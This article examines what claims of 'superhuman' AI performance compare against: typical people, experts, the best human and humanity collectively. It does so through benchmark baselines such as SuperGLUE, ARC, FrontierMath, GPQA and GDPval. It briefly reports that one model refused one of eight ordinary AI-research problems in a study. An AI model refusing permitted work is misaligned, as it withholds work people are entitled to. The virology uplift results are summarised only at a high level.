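# What "superhuman performance" can mean: comparing AI with a typical person, an expert, the best human and humanity as a whole

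## What a claim of superhuman performance compares

People call an AI system superhuman when it does a task better than humans. The clearest cases come from games, where everyone knows who the human opponent was. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson later beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two celebrated players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The word has since spread to written tests, where a program's score is compared with a figure marked "human". It is often hard to tell whose performance that figure represents. It may come from a few dozen people paid through a website, a panel of specialists, or a vote.

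*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" "a vague term". Anyone making such a claim can remove most of the vagueness by stating five things: the task, the measure, the people the AI is compared with, the statistic used to represent those people, and the conditions for both the AI and the people. These people are the *comparison class*, and their score, whether measured or estimated, is the *human baseline*.

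### The parts of a comparison

The task is what the system and the people did, which is often narrower than the headline suggests. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored at or above human level on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* rejects the inference that GPT-4 could practise law as well as a person. People who score well on the exam tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, but that link isn't guaranteed in a program.

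The measure turns performance into a number. Chess has an unusually good measure because programs can play each other. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, points out that a grandmaster playing a chess program might not be able to tell whether it was a little stronger or vastly stronger, but games between programs can settle this. When a test uses human answers as the key, full marks mean full agreement with the people who wrote it, so the test can't show that a system understands the questions better than they did. A measure can also understate human performance. On SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the human score came from checking one paid worker's answers against those of other workers, so reasonable disagreement about which words to highlight counted as human error.

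Whoever compares an AI with a group of people has to reduce the group's many scores to one. They usually choose the average or median, a percentile (the score that, say, 90% of the people fall below) or the maximum. Two other statistics describe the group more than any member of it. *Coverage* is the share of tasks that at least one member can do. A *pooled judgement* is one answer formed from many people's answers, for example by a vote. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests, on six of which the best programs had overtaken the human baseline. They found that this baseline was not the same statistic on every test. Most of the human figures came from a majority vote among several workers, but the figure for a test of word meanings was an average of individual scores. On almost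 every test, the people had also answered only a sample of the questions the programs faced, in one case 3%.

Conditions include time, tools, pay and the number of attempts. Recorded pay for the human baselines in SuperGLUE ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the $3.60 rate helps explain one of the programs' larger leads. The number of attempts matters at least as much. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. On the harder of the two public sets, people solved an average of 47.8% of the puzzles with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. A program that solves 55% therefore scores above the average person with one attempt but below the average person with two, and most reports of its score would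 leave out the number of attempts allowed.

Published standards cover how to run and report these comparisons. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish the number of participants, their qualifications and pay, the statistic and its uncertainty, and any important difference between the human test and the AI test. Reports often fall short of these standards. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

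### Four comparison classes

Four answers to "better than whom?" recur.

- A *typical person* is the average or median member of a stated general population. The population needs stating: *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which leaves out a good part of the world.
- An *expert* is a person with stated training or experience in the task's field. The word alone fixes no level of skill, since it fits both a doctoral student and a Fields Medallist.
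- The *best human* is the top performer among all living people. The top scorer in a sample of fifty volunteers is usually someone else.
- *Humanity as a whole* means what people can do together by pooling knowledge, specialising, organising, using tools and taking time.

Whether an AI's score counts as superhuman can depend on which class of humans it is compared with. For years, researchers graded AI programs at old Atari video games on a scale that put random play at 0% and the usual human baseline, a beginner's score, at 100%. Rainbow, a well-known program of the time, had a median score of 200% across the games, which was superhuman on that scale. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) placed the human world records on the same scale, and their median was about 4,400%, far above Rainbow's.

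### Two readings of "better than all humans"

A claim that an AI is "better than all humans" can mean that it is better than each person individually or better than all of them working together. The strongest person in a village can beat any other villager at tug-of-war but will still lose to the rest of the village combined.

Logicians call a predicate *distributive* if it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them, and *collective* otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) gives examples of both. "Is on the table" is distributive, because some apples are on the table exactly when each apple is. "Form a circle" is collective, because twelve people can form a circle although none of them does so individually. "Beaten by the AI" can be read either way, and English grammar doesn't show which reading a speaker means.

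Some speakers distinguish between surpassing any individual human and surpassing humanity as a whole. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be "smarter than any human" by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest, and "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He gave no measure for either milestone. But he put about four years between them even though he thought AI was advancing very fast, so he evidently considers the collective standard much harder to meet.

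### Five people and ten questions

An invented example shows how much the readings of "superhuman" can differ. Five people take a ten-question test. A tick marks a correct answer.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | | | 3 |
| Person 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | | 4 |
| Person 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | | 4 |
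| Person 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | 6 |
| Person 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 7 |
| People who solved it | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

The median score is 4 and the best is 7. Coverage is 9, since every question except the tenth has at least one person who can answer it.

An AI that scores 5 beats the median person but loses to Persons 4 and 5. An AI that scores 8 beats each of the five people, so it is better than the best human in this tiny population. It still falls short of coverage, because the group can answer more than the strongest person's seven questions. Only Person 3 can answer question 8, and only Person 4 can answer question 9.

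If the five people vote and an answer needs three matching votes to count, the group scores 4, because only questions 1 to 4 have three or more people who know the answer. That is lower than Person 5's score alone and lower than the score of the AI that got 5. The same five people score 4 by voting and 9 by coverage, so the group has no single score for an AI to beat. Coverage is the more generous measure because it assumes that someone will recognise the right answer when only one person has it. The table also doesn't show what might happen if the five talked to each other. They might combine partial ideas to solve question 10, or talk Person 4 out of a correct answer to question 9.

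If "human-level at everything" means "as good as any human at everything", no individual human meets the standard. To match the best person on each question in the table, an AI has to solve all nine questions that somebody can solve, but no single person solves more than seven. This standard is the same as coverage in the table, even though the people have not worked together. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) likewise points out that no human brain is as good as every other at every task.

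Totals also don't show which questions a system solved. An AI that scored 5 and solved question 10 would score lower than two of the five people, even though none of them can solve that question.

A real contest produced results much like those in the table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, held it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, according to its notice for the *FrontierMath competition*. About forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists, formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. They could use the internet but not AI tools, and the top three teams won cash prizes. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22% of the problems. The teams generally solved between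 13% and 26% each, with an average of 19%. Together they solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The model therefore beat the average team but scored below the best team and well below the teams' combined score. It solved no problem that all the teams missed. The human figures are all for teams, so they don't measure how well one person would do.

Epoch AI thought the 35% figure overstated human performance, because the humans in effect had eight tries at each problem and the model had one. It judged that a fair figure for the contest was between 20% and 30%. It then reweighted the results to match the mix of difficulty in the full FrontierMath set, which raised the team average to about 30% and coverage to 52%. Epoch AI doubted this step, because the same reweighting would have given o4-mini 37% on the full set, where it actually scored 19%. The human baselines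 from this contest, in which forty people worked for one afternoon, therefore ranged from 19% to 52%, depending on how the results were counted and weighted.

AI has since scored well above that range. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, reached about 88% on the hardest tier of a corrected version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. The contest used the original version, so some of its human and AI scores may be based on faulty questions.

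The gap between an average and coverage is widest on the ARC puzzles. People averaged 64.2% on the harder set with three attempts at each puzzle, yet 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten or so people who tried them. A program that scored 80% would be far above the average and far below coverage. LeGris and colleagues label the 98.8% "best" in their results, which could suggest that one person achieved it, but nobody could have, because each participant got only five puzzles. On a separate, private set of ARC puzzles, two testers attempted every puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they scored 97% and 98%, and together they covered 100%. When individuals already solve nearly everything, a group can add very little to its best member's score, so the choice of statistic hardly matters. On tests where people know different things, that choice can determine whether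 a program counts as superhuman.

### Strength and effort

All of these comparisons concern strength, meaning how good the performance is. They don't measure how much money, time or computation the system uses, or how many tries it needs. A system that outperforms every living person for $10,000 a task is impressive in a different way from one that outperforms the average person for a penny, and calling both superhuman hides that difference.

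AI Impacts (2014) makes the same distinction between AI that is human-level at any cost and AI that is human-level at human cost, and argues that each matters for different purposes. An employer deciding whether to replace staff cares about the price. A government worried about what a hostile system could do should care about the capability even if the system is extremely expensive to run, because somebody might still pay for it.

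Judgments about effort can also change much faster than judgments about strength. When an early version of OpenAI's o3 model did well on the original ARC puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* put the cost per puzzle at roughly $5 for a human solver and $27 for the model in its cheaper mode. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests on the puzzles, described the model as arguably approaching human level but not yet economical. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on those puzzles and on their harder successor, at a negligible cost per task.

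A test can include effort in its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with a set of small games that come without instructions, where the score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. A program that tries every option until something works scores badly even if it wins. But only moves that affect the game count. A program can reason between moves for any length of time, and at any expense, without lowering its score, so it could match the human baseline and still cost a thousand times as much to run.

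## Better than a typical person

The typical person is the easiest of the four comparison classes to measure. Researchers can give the same test to a random sample of a stated population and calculate how far the sample's results are likely to be from the population's. If an AI system outscores half of a random sample of 1,000 adults, it very probably outscores between 47% and 53% of all adults. Researchers cannot calculate a similar margin for the best human, because a sample's top score is a poor guide to the top score outside it. Voters and ministers who know nothing about the test can also understand and use a result such as "better than 80% of adults at following written instructions".

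### A percentile for each ability

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a full plan for this kind of comparison. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

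Testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an outside party checks the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and calculate the percentage of those adults the system outscores on each faculty. This produces ten separate percentiles. If a system is at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 10th in learning, the separate scores show the weakness that an average would obscure.

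The researchers expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. That is a higher standard than "better than a typical person" suggests, because few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but still less than half.

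Nobody has yet carried out the whole plan. The framework's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the researchers find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Sampling people is also the easier half of the job. Even with a larger human sample, an AI system can give very different results when it repeats a task, and a test of reasoning may measure something else.

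### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar-sounding standard, defining AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

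The 57% is the share of the test that GPT-5 could do, not the share of adults it outscored. The DeepMind researchers criticize earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues define a score of 100% as that of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test. A college degree doesn't guarantee that mastery, so plenty of graduates would presumably score lower. They also rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people collectively know. Their standard is therefore above the typical person but far below humanity as a whole.

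*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for naming its reference class precisely, but finds it less clear on whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people will look only at the total score. A system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

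### How language tests came to report superhuman scores

Both proposals came years after "superhuman" had become a common word in language research. From about 2016, researchers released public tests with leaderboards, many of which included a row for humans. By 2023, according to Declerck and colleagues, humans had fallen to 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on its predecessor GLUE and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test.

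The human row often showed something other than a typical person's score. On six of the ten SuperGLUE tests, the organisers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round, then took a majority vote of five. If five workers each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. So some human scores were probably higher than a typical person's, while others, such as the one from workers paid $3.60 an hour, may have been lower.

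Small samples also make these comparisons less certain. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89%, but they answered only 100 questions, or 3% of the test. Their score therefore has a margin of error of about six points either way. The best program scored 92.4%, so its lead could be due to which questions the people were given.

Some of the answer keys were also wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. MultiRC, another of the reading tests, has a question about what changes the motion of a moving object. Its key marks "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect, so anyone who judges both the same way loses a mark. Programs that train on thousands of similar examples can learn a test's quirks, but people new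 to the test can't. The best program led the humans on MultiRC by 7.8 points, and some of that lead may come from matching the key's mistakes.

Declerck and colleagues also cited evidence that programs were relying on material they had seen in training. One question-answering program's score fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. They concluded that the scores gave no real evidence of superhuman ability, but that nobody could claim the opposite either, because no one had run a fair comparison.

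The high scores of that period came from programs trained for those tests. ChatGPT, a general chatbot, got only 58% on COPA, a SuperGLUE test of cause and effect on which the human baseline was 100%. General models have since improved so much that SuperGLUE and SQuAD no longer distinguish the leading ones, and developers now mostly report results on harder exams and longer tasks. Declerck and colleagues still found humans ahead in mathematics, but the FrontierMath scores show that this lead has also gone.

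### What "solvable by humans" means

The human testing for the ARC puzzles was more careful. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing the harder puzzle set of that name on 407 members of the public, who earned at least $115 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each puzzle solved. A puzzle stayed in the set only if at least two people had solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. ARC Prize then listed the "human panel" at 100%.

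No single person had scored 100% on the new puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, the 98% listed for humans on the original puzzles was one person's score on the whole private set. A reader who saw 98% and 100% together would conclude that the new puzzles were slightly easier for people, though the designers had made them harder. The same human testing supports several much lower figures.

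| What the figure counts | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Successful attempts, grouped by puzzle | 75% |
| Successful attempts at individual test grids | 66% |
| Average human score on ARC Prize's website | 60% |
| Forum post's estimate for the puzzles used to rank AI models | 53% or lower |

The post bases the last figure on a chart in which nine or ten people tried each of those puzzles and about 4.8, on average, solved it. The post suggests that the 75% figure is higher because it covers many easy practice puzzles.

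The two-person rule lets through puzzles that most people can't do. If only one adult in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 62% chance that at least two will succeed and the puzzle will go into the set as "solvable by humans". A puzzle that only one adult in ten can solve gets through 26% of the time. On the other hand, according to the post, paying people per puzzle solved in a fixed session encourages them to abandon hard ones, so the averages may understate what they could do with patience.

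The choice of average makes no difference for current models. In May 2025 the best AI systems scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. GPT-6.2's score is above 95%, a level the forum post had predicted no system would ever pass. High scores also come from outside the largest companies. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams in the foundation's annual contest passed 85% with open-source programs that run offline. The previous year's winner scored 24%.

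### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that come without instructions, similarly includes a game only if at least two of about ten people finish it. Here too, the typical participant did much worse than "100% solvable" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games, on which ARC Prize ranks AI models, are even harder.

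*ARC-AGI-3* scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of moves by the player's number and squaring the result, so a player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more, so a player who finishes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40% for the game.

The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, which excludes those who got stuck. A score of 100% therefore describes someone who plays at a good pace and never gets stuck, but most attempts at the public games ended with the player stuck or giving up. The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 objects that this sets humans at 100% by definition, without reporting how the average person scores. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and switched to the median because one lucky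 run could distort the standard.

In March 2026 the best model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In November GPT-6.2 reached 100%, though Faisal notes that this was only in the adapted setup.

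News coverage often ignored the difference in setup. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted setup, with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, from the standard one.

The adapted setup looks fairer for comparing AI with people, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a move ago without having to write it down. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to treat all developers alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the model clearly beat the typical participant.

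The answer is less certain for the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% may well be above the average participant's score, but it comes from the private games, and ARC Prize has released human replays only for the public ones. ARC Prize doesn't call the model an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

### Ordinary work and skilled work

An AI that beats a typical person at a task most people can do is useful to a great many people. People write their own letters, compare their own insurance policies and plan their own journeys, usually because a specialist would cost too much. An AI that does these tasks better than they would alone can be worth using, even if a specialist would do better.

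The comparison is also informative about jobs that a newcomer can learn in a day or two. It is less informative about most other jobs, including many unskilled ones, because the workers have had practice. A cashier with six months' experience is much faster at the till than the median adult, so an employer thinking of replacing her should compare the machine with her. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and the DeepMind researchers say that tests of mental faculties can't replace testing a system on the actual work.

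Comparing a system with a typical person is almost uninformative for skilled work. Most adults can't read a chest X-ray or prove a theorem, so they score close to zero on a test of either, and a system can beat them by doing only slightly better. A program that solved 2% of the FrontierMath problems would probably outscore nearly every adult, but it would be of little use to a mathematician. If it then improved to 90%, its percentile among the general population would hardly move. To see that improvement, researchers have to compare the program with people who can do mathematics.

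## Better than experts in the field

One reason to compare AI with experts is that they do most skilled work now. A hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays would otherwise pay a radiologist to read them, so it needs to know how the software compares with a radiologist. A law firm or research laboratory that hands work to an AI faces the same question. Courts use a similar comparison in negligence cases, where they generally judge a doctor's care against that of a competent doctor in the same field, rather than that of a layperson or the best doctor alive.

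The expert level also matters for dangerous knowledge. Few people know how to grow and modify viruses, and that scarcity gives everyone else some protection. An AI with a virologist's practical knowledge would weaken that protection, because it could advise any number of beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to people with little or no experience of the subject. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also taken. The models often scored higher on their own than the beginners did with their help, which suggests that the beginners weren't using them as well as they could.

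### A ladder of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a scale that compares AI systems with skilled people. It gives examples at every level of narrow systems, each built for one task or a few.

| Level | Performance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
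| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The top level instead compares a system with the best human. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of mental tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging" overall, although they thought it "Competent" at short essays and simple programming. They did not specify which tasks the range should include or what share of them a system must pass.

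"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means everyone who is literate and fluent in English. The choice of population largely determines the result. Imagine a country with 50 million adults, of whom 5,000 are radiologists, and suppose that every radiologist reads X-rays better than any other adult. Software that matches the median radiologist outscores 99.995% of adults, and software that is worse than every radiologist but better than everyone else outscores 99.99%. Compared only with radiologists, however, the first program is "Competent" and the second falls below that level.

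The definition doesn't specify how skilled people must be to be included in the comparison. A chess program at the 90th percentile of people who know the rules could lose to most tournament players. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Most people can't draw well, so a comparison with working illustrators might have given a lower rating.

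The labels can also mislead anyone who takes "expert" in its everyday sense. Tens of millions of people are at or above the 90th percentile of fluent English writers, and most of them don't write for a living. A heart surgeon at the 40th percentile of heart surgeons is an expert by any ordinary standard, but an AI with her ability would fall short of "Competent".

### One word, several baselines

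Most published comparisons report a single score for "experts" or "professionals" instead of placing the AI on a percentile scale. How researchers obtained that score can determine whether the AI beats it.

Speech recognition provided an early example. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations, with each getting about 5.9% of the words wrong. Microsoft had put the recordings through its usual transcription process, in which one person transcribes the conversation and a second listens again and corrects the transcript. In March 2017 IBM used a more thorough procedure, in which three people transcribed the calls independently and a fourth checked their work. IBM took the most accurate result as the human baseline, an error rate of 5.1%, which Microsoft's system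 had not reached. IBM's own system had an error rate of 5.5%, so it was better than humans by Microsoft's figure and worse by IBM's. On a second set of calls, mostly between relatives and friends, the human error rates were even further apart, at 11.3% in Microsoft's measurement and 6.8% in IBM's.

Later in 2017, Stanford researchers made a similar claim in medicine, announcing that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than radiologists. They had compared it with four radiologists on 420 images using the F1 score, which rises when a reader finds more true cases and falls with false alarms. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, but one of the four scored 0.442. CheXNet would have narrowly lost if the researchers had used the best radiologist as their baseline, as IBM did with its transcribers. The test also had no independent answer key, so the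 scores measured how well each reader agreed with the others. The radiologists saw a single frontal image without the patient's history, which they would normally have. Because all four came from one university and worked under these conditions, their results can't show how radiologists in general would perform.

GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by specialists with doctorates, also has two expert scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores on many AI tests, lists both for a hard subset called GPQA Diamond. The test's creators reported 81.2% for experts who had a doctorate in the relevant subject or were studying for one. Specialists whom OpenAI later recruited scored 69.7%. A model that scored 75% would have outperformed the second group but not the first.

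The higher figure probably overstates experts' accuracy. Questions entered the subset partly because experts had answered them correctly and clever outsiders hadn't, which raises the experts' score and lowers the outsiders'. People with comparable training in other subjects scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The choice of baseline no longer matters for the leading models. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

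*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI research ability against a deliberately high baseline. It measures "experimental taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two researchers, and three on average, attempted each of eight problems in AI development, and the best attempt at each problem became the "expert baseline". The best of three people picked at random from a profession is, on average, at about its 75th percentile, so this baseline is well above a typical expert but well below the top of the field.

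Each researcher had experience related to the problem and was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. The humans and the models each had 40 hours of computing on one chip, within a limit of 120 hours, and the same AI assistant wrote the code for both. The humans couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

The baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's figure averages six runs per problem, while the human figure comes from the best attempt, so the comparison if anything understates the model's advantage. For Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, the factor was 1.68 on the seven problems it did not refuse, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it is unclear whether it beat the experts.

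Each problem came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the factor for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were so few problems, and no humans attempted the harder version, so it's unclear how much worse they would have done. The transcripts suggest one strength of the best human researchers, who began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

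### Virology, office work and diagnosis

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. It is one of the fairer comparisons with experts because the virologists answered questions within their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. Laboratory scientists often ask colleagues about failed experiments, so this last restriction put the virologists at some disadvantage.

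The virologists scored only 22.1%, largely because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person must identify all the true ones to earn the mark. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get a five-statement question right only 24% of the time. The images in many of the questions don't seem to explain the low score, since *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images.

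Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of the virologists. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of the company's safety tests. In a trial covered by the same digest, people used the model to help plan virology work. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none was a complete protocol. A model can therefore answer troubleshooting questions better than a virologist without enabling a beginner to work at a virologist's level.

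The best-known comparison for office and professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, based the tasks on work they had done. They had an average of 14 years' experience, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other people in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI versions, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison. The experts were therefore working in their own field, on familiar material, with realistic amounts of time.

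In the original results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model needs slightly more than 50% to equal the professionals. If graders call a tenth of the pairs equal, a model as good as the professionals will win 45% and tie 10%, for a total of 55%. GPT-5.2's score is well above that. Individual verdicts are less certain, because two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Graders could also sometimes guess which version came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

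The GDPval tasks leave out much of what professionals do. The instructions contain all the necessary background, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. The test also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. If a model matches an accountant on these tasks, an employer knows that it can do some of the accountant's work from a good brief, but not whether it could work out what the client wants.

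The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found that leading models outscored "domain experts" on technical and scientific tests in 2025. A reader objected that this clearly wasn't true in one sense, since experts were still employable. The Lab replied that its finding covers accuracy on well-defined questions under time limits, and doesn't mean a model can replace those experts. Both points are reasonable, but readers will usually take a headline about AI surpassing experts to mean more than accuracy on a test.

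In a study of medical diagnosis, AI had a much larger lead over the experts, who worked under worse conditions. In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test doctors and AI systems. Each started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3, was right in up to 85.5% of cases. The 21 doctors averaged 20% on the cases they saw.

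The doctors were generalists and couldn't search for information, a restriction that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes beside the result. Journals publish such cases because they are unusual, and a family doctor faced with one would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The study is good evidence that the system beats an unaided generalist on rare diseases, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a specialist in the relevant disease, or with the same generalist using a search engine.

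Restrictions like these can change whether AI or people score higher. *HumanVQA* compared 20 AI models with ordinary people at answering questions about pictures. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, but only six beat people who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. No one has run an equivalent experiment on the diagnosis cases, so nobody knows how much of the 65-point lead would remain if the doctors could use their normal tools.

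### What an expert baseline should report

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI testing in 2025. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they found that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about how humans and AI compare. Drawing on their work, *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that many studies test too few people or give them a shortened or altered version of the test. Others compare a model with the "human average" without stating how much expertise those humans had.

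The Lab's own attempt to combine scores from many tests suffered from thin data, since most of its human groups had results from only two to four tests. When the Lab included tests of common sense, average people ranked as more capable than experts. The average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. The Lab removed the common-sense tests from its main analysis, which restored the expected order but narrowed what the ranking covers.

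*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to publish, at minimum, the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, a summary of their scores, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, a report must also include the remaining details, such as how the researchers recruited people and how long a typical question took. A developer that gives no human baseline should explain why and offer some other way to interpret the result. Meeting these requirements can't make a poor comparison fair, but it would have let readers see most of the problems in the CheXNet and diagnosis comparisons.

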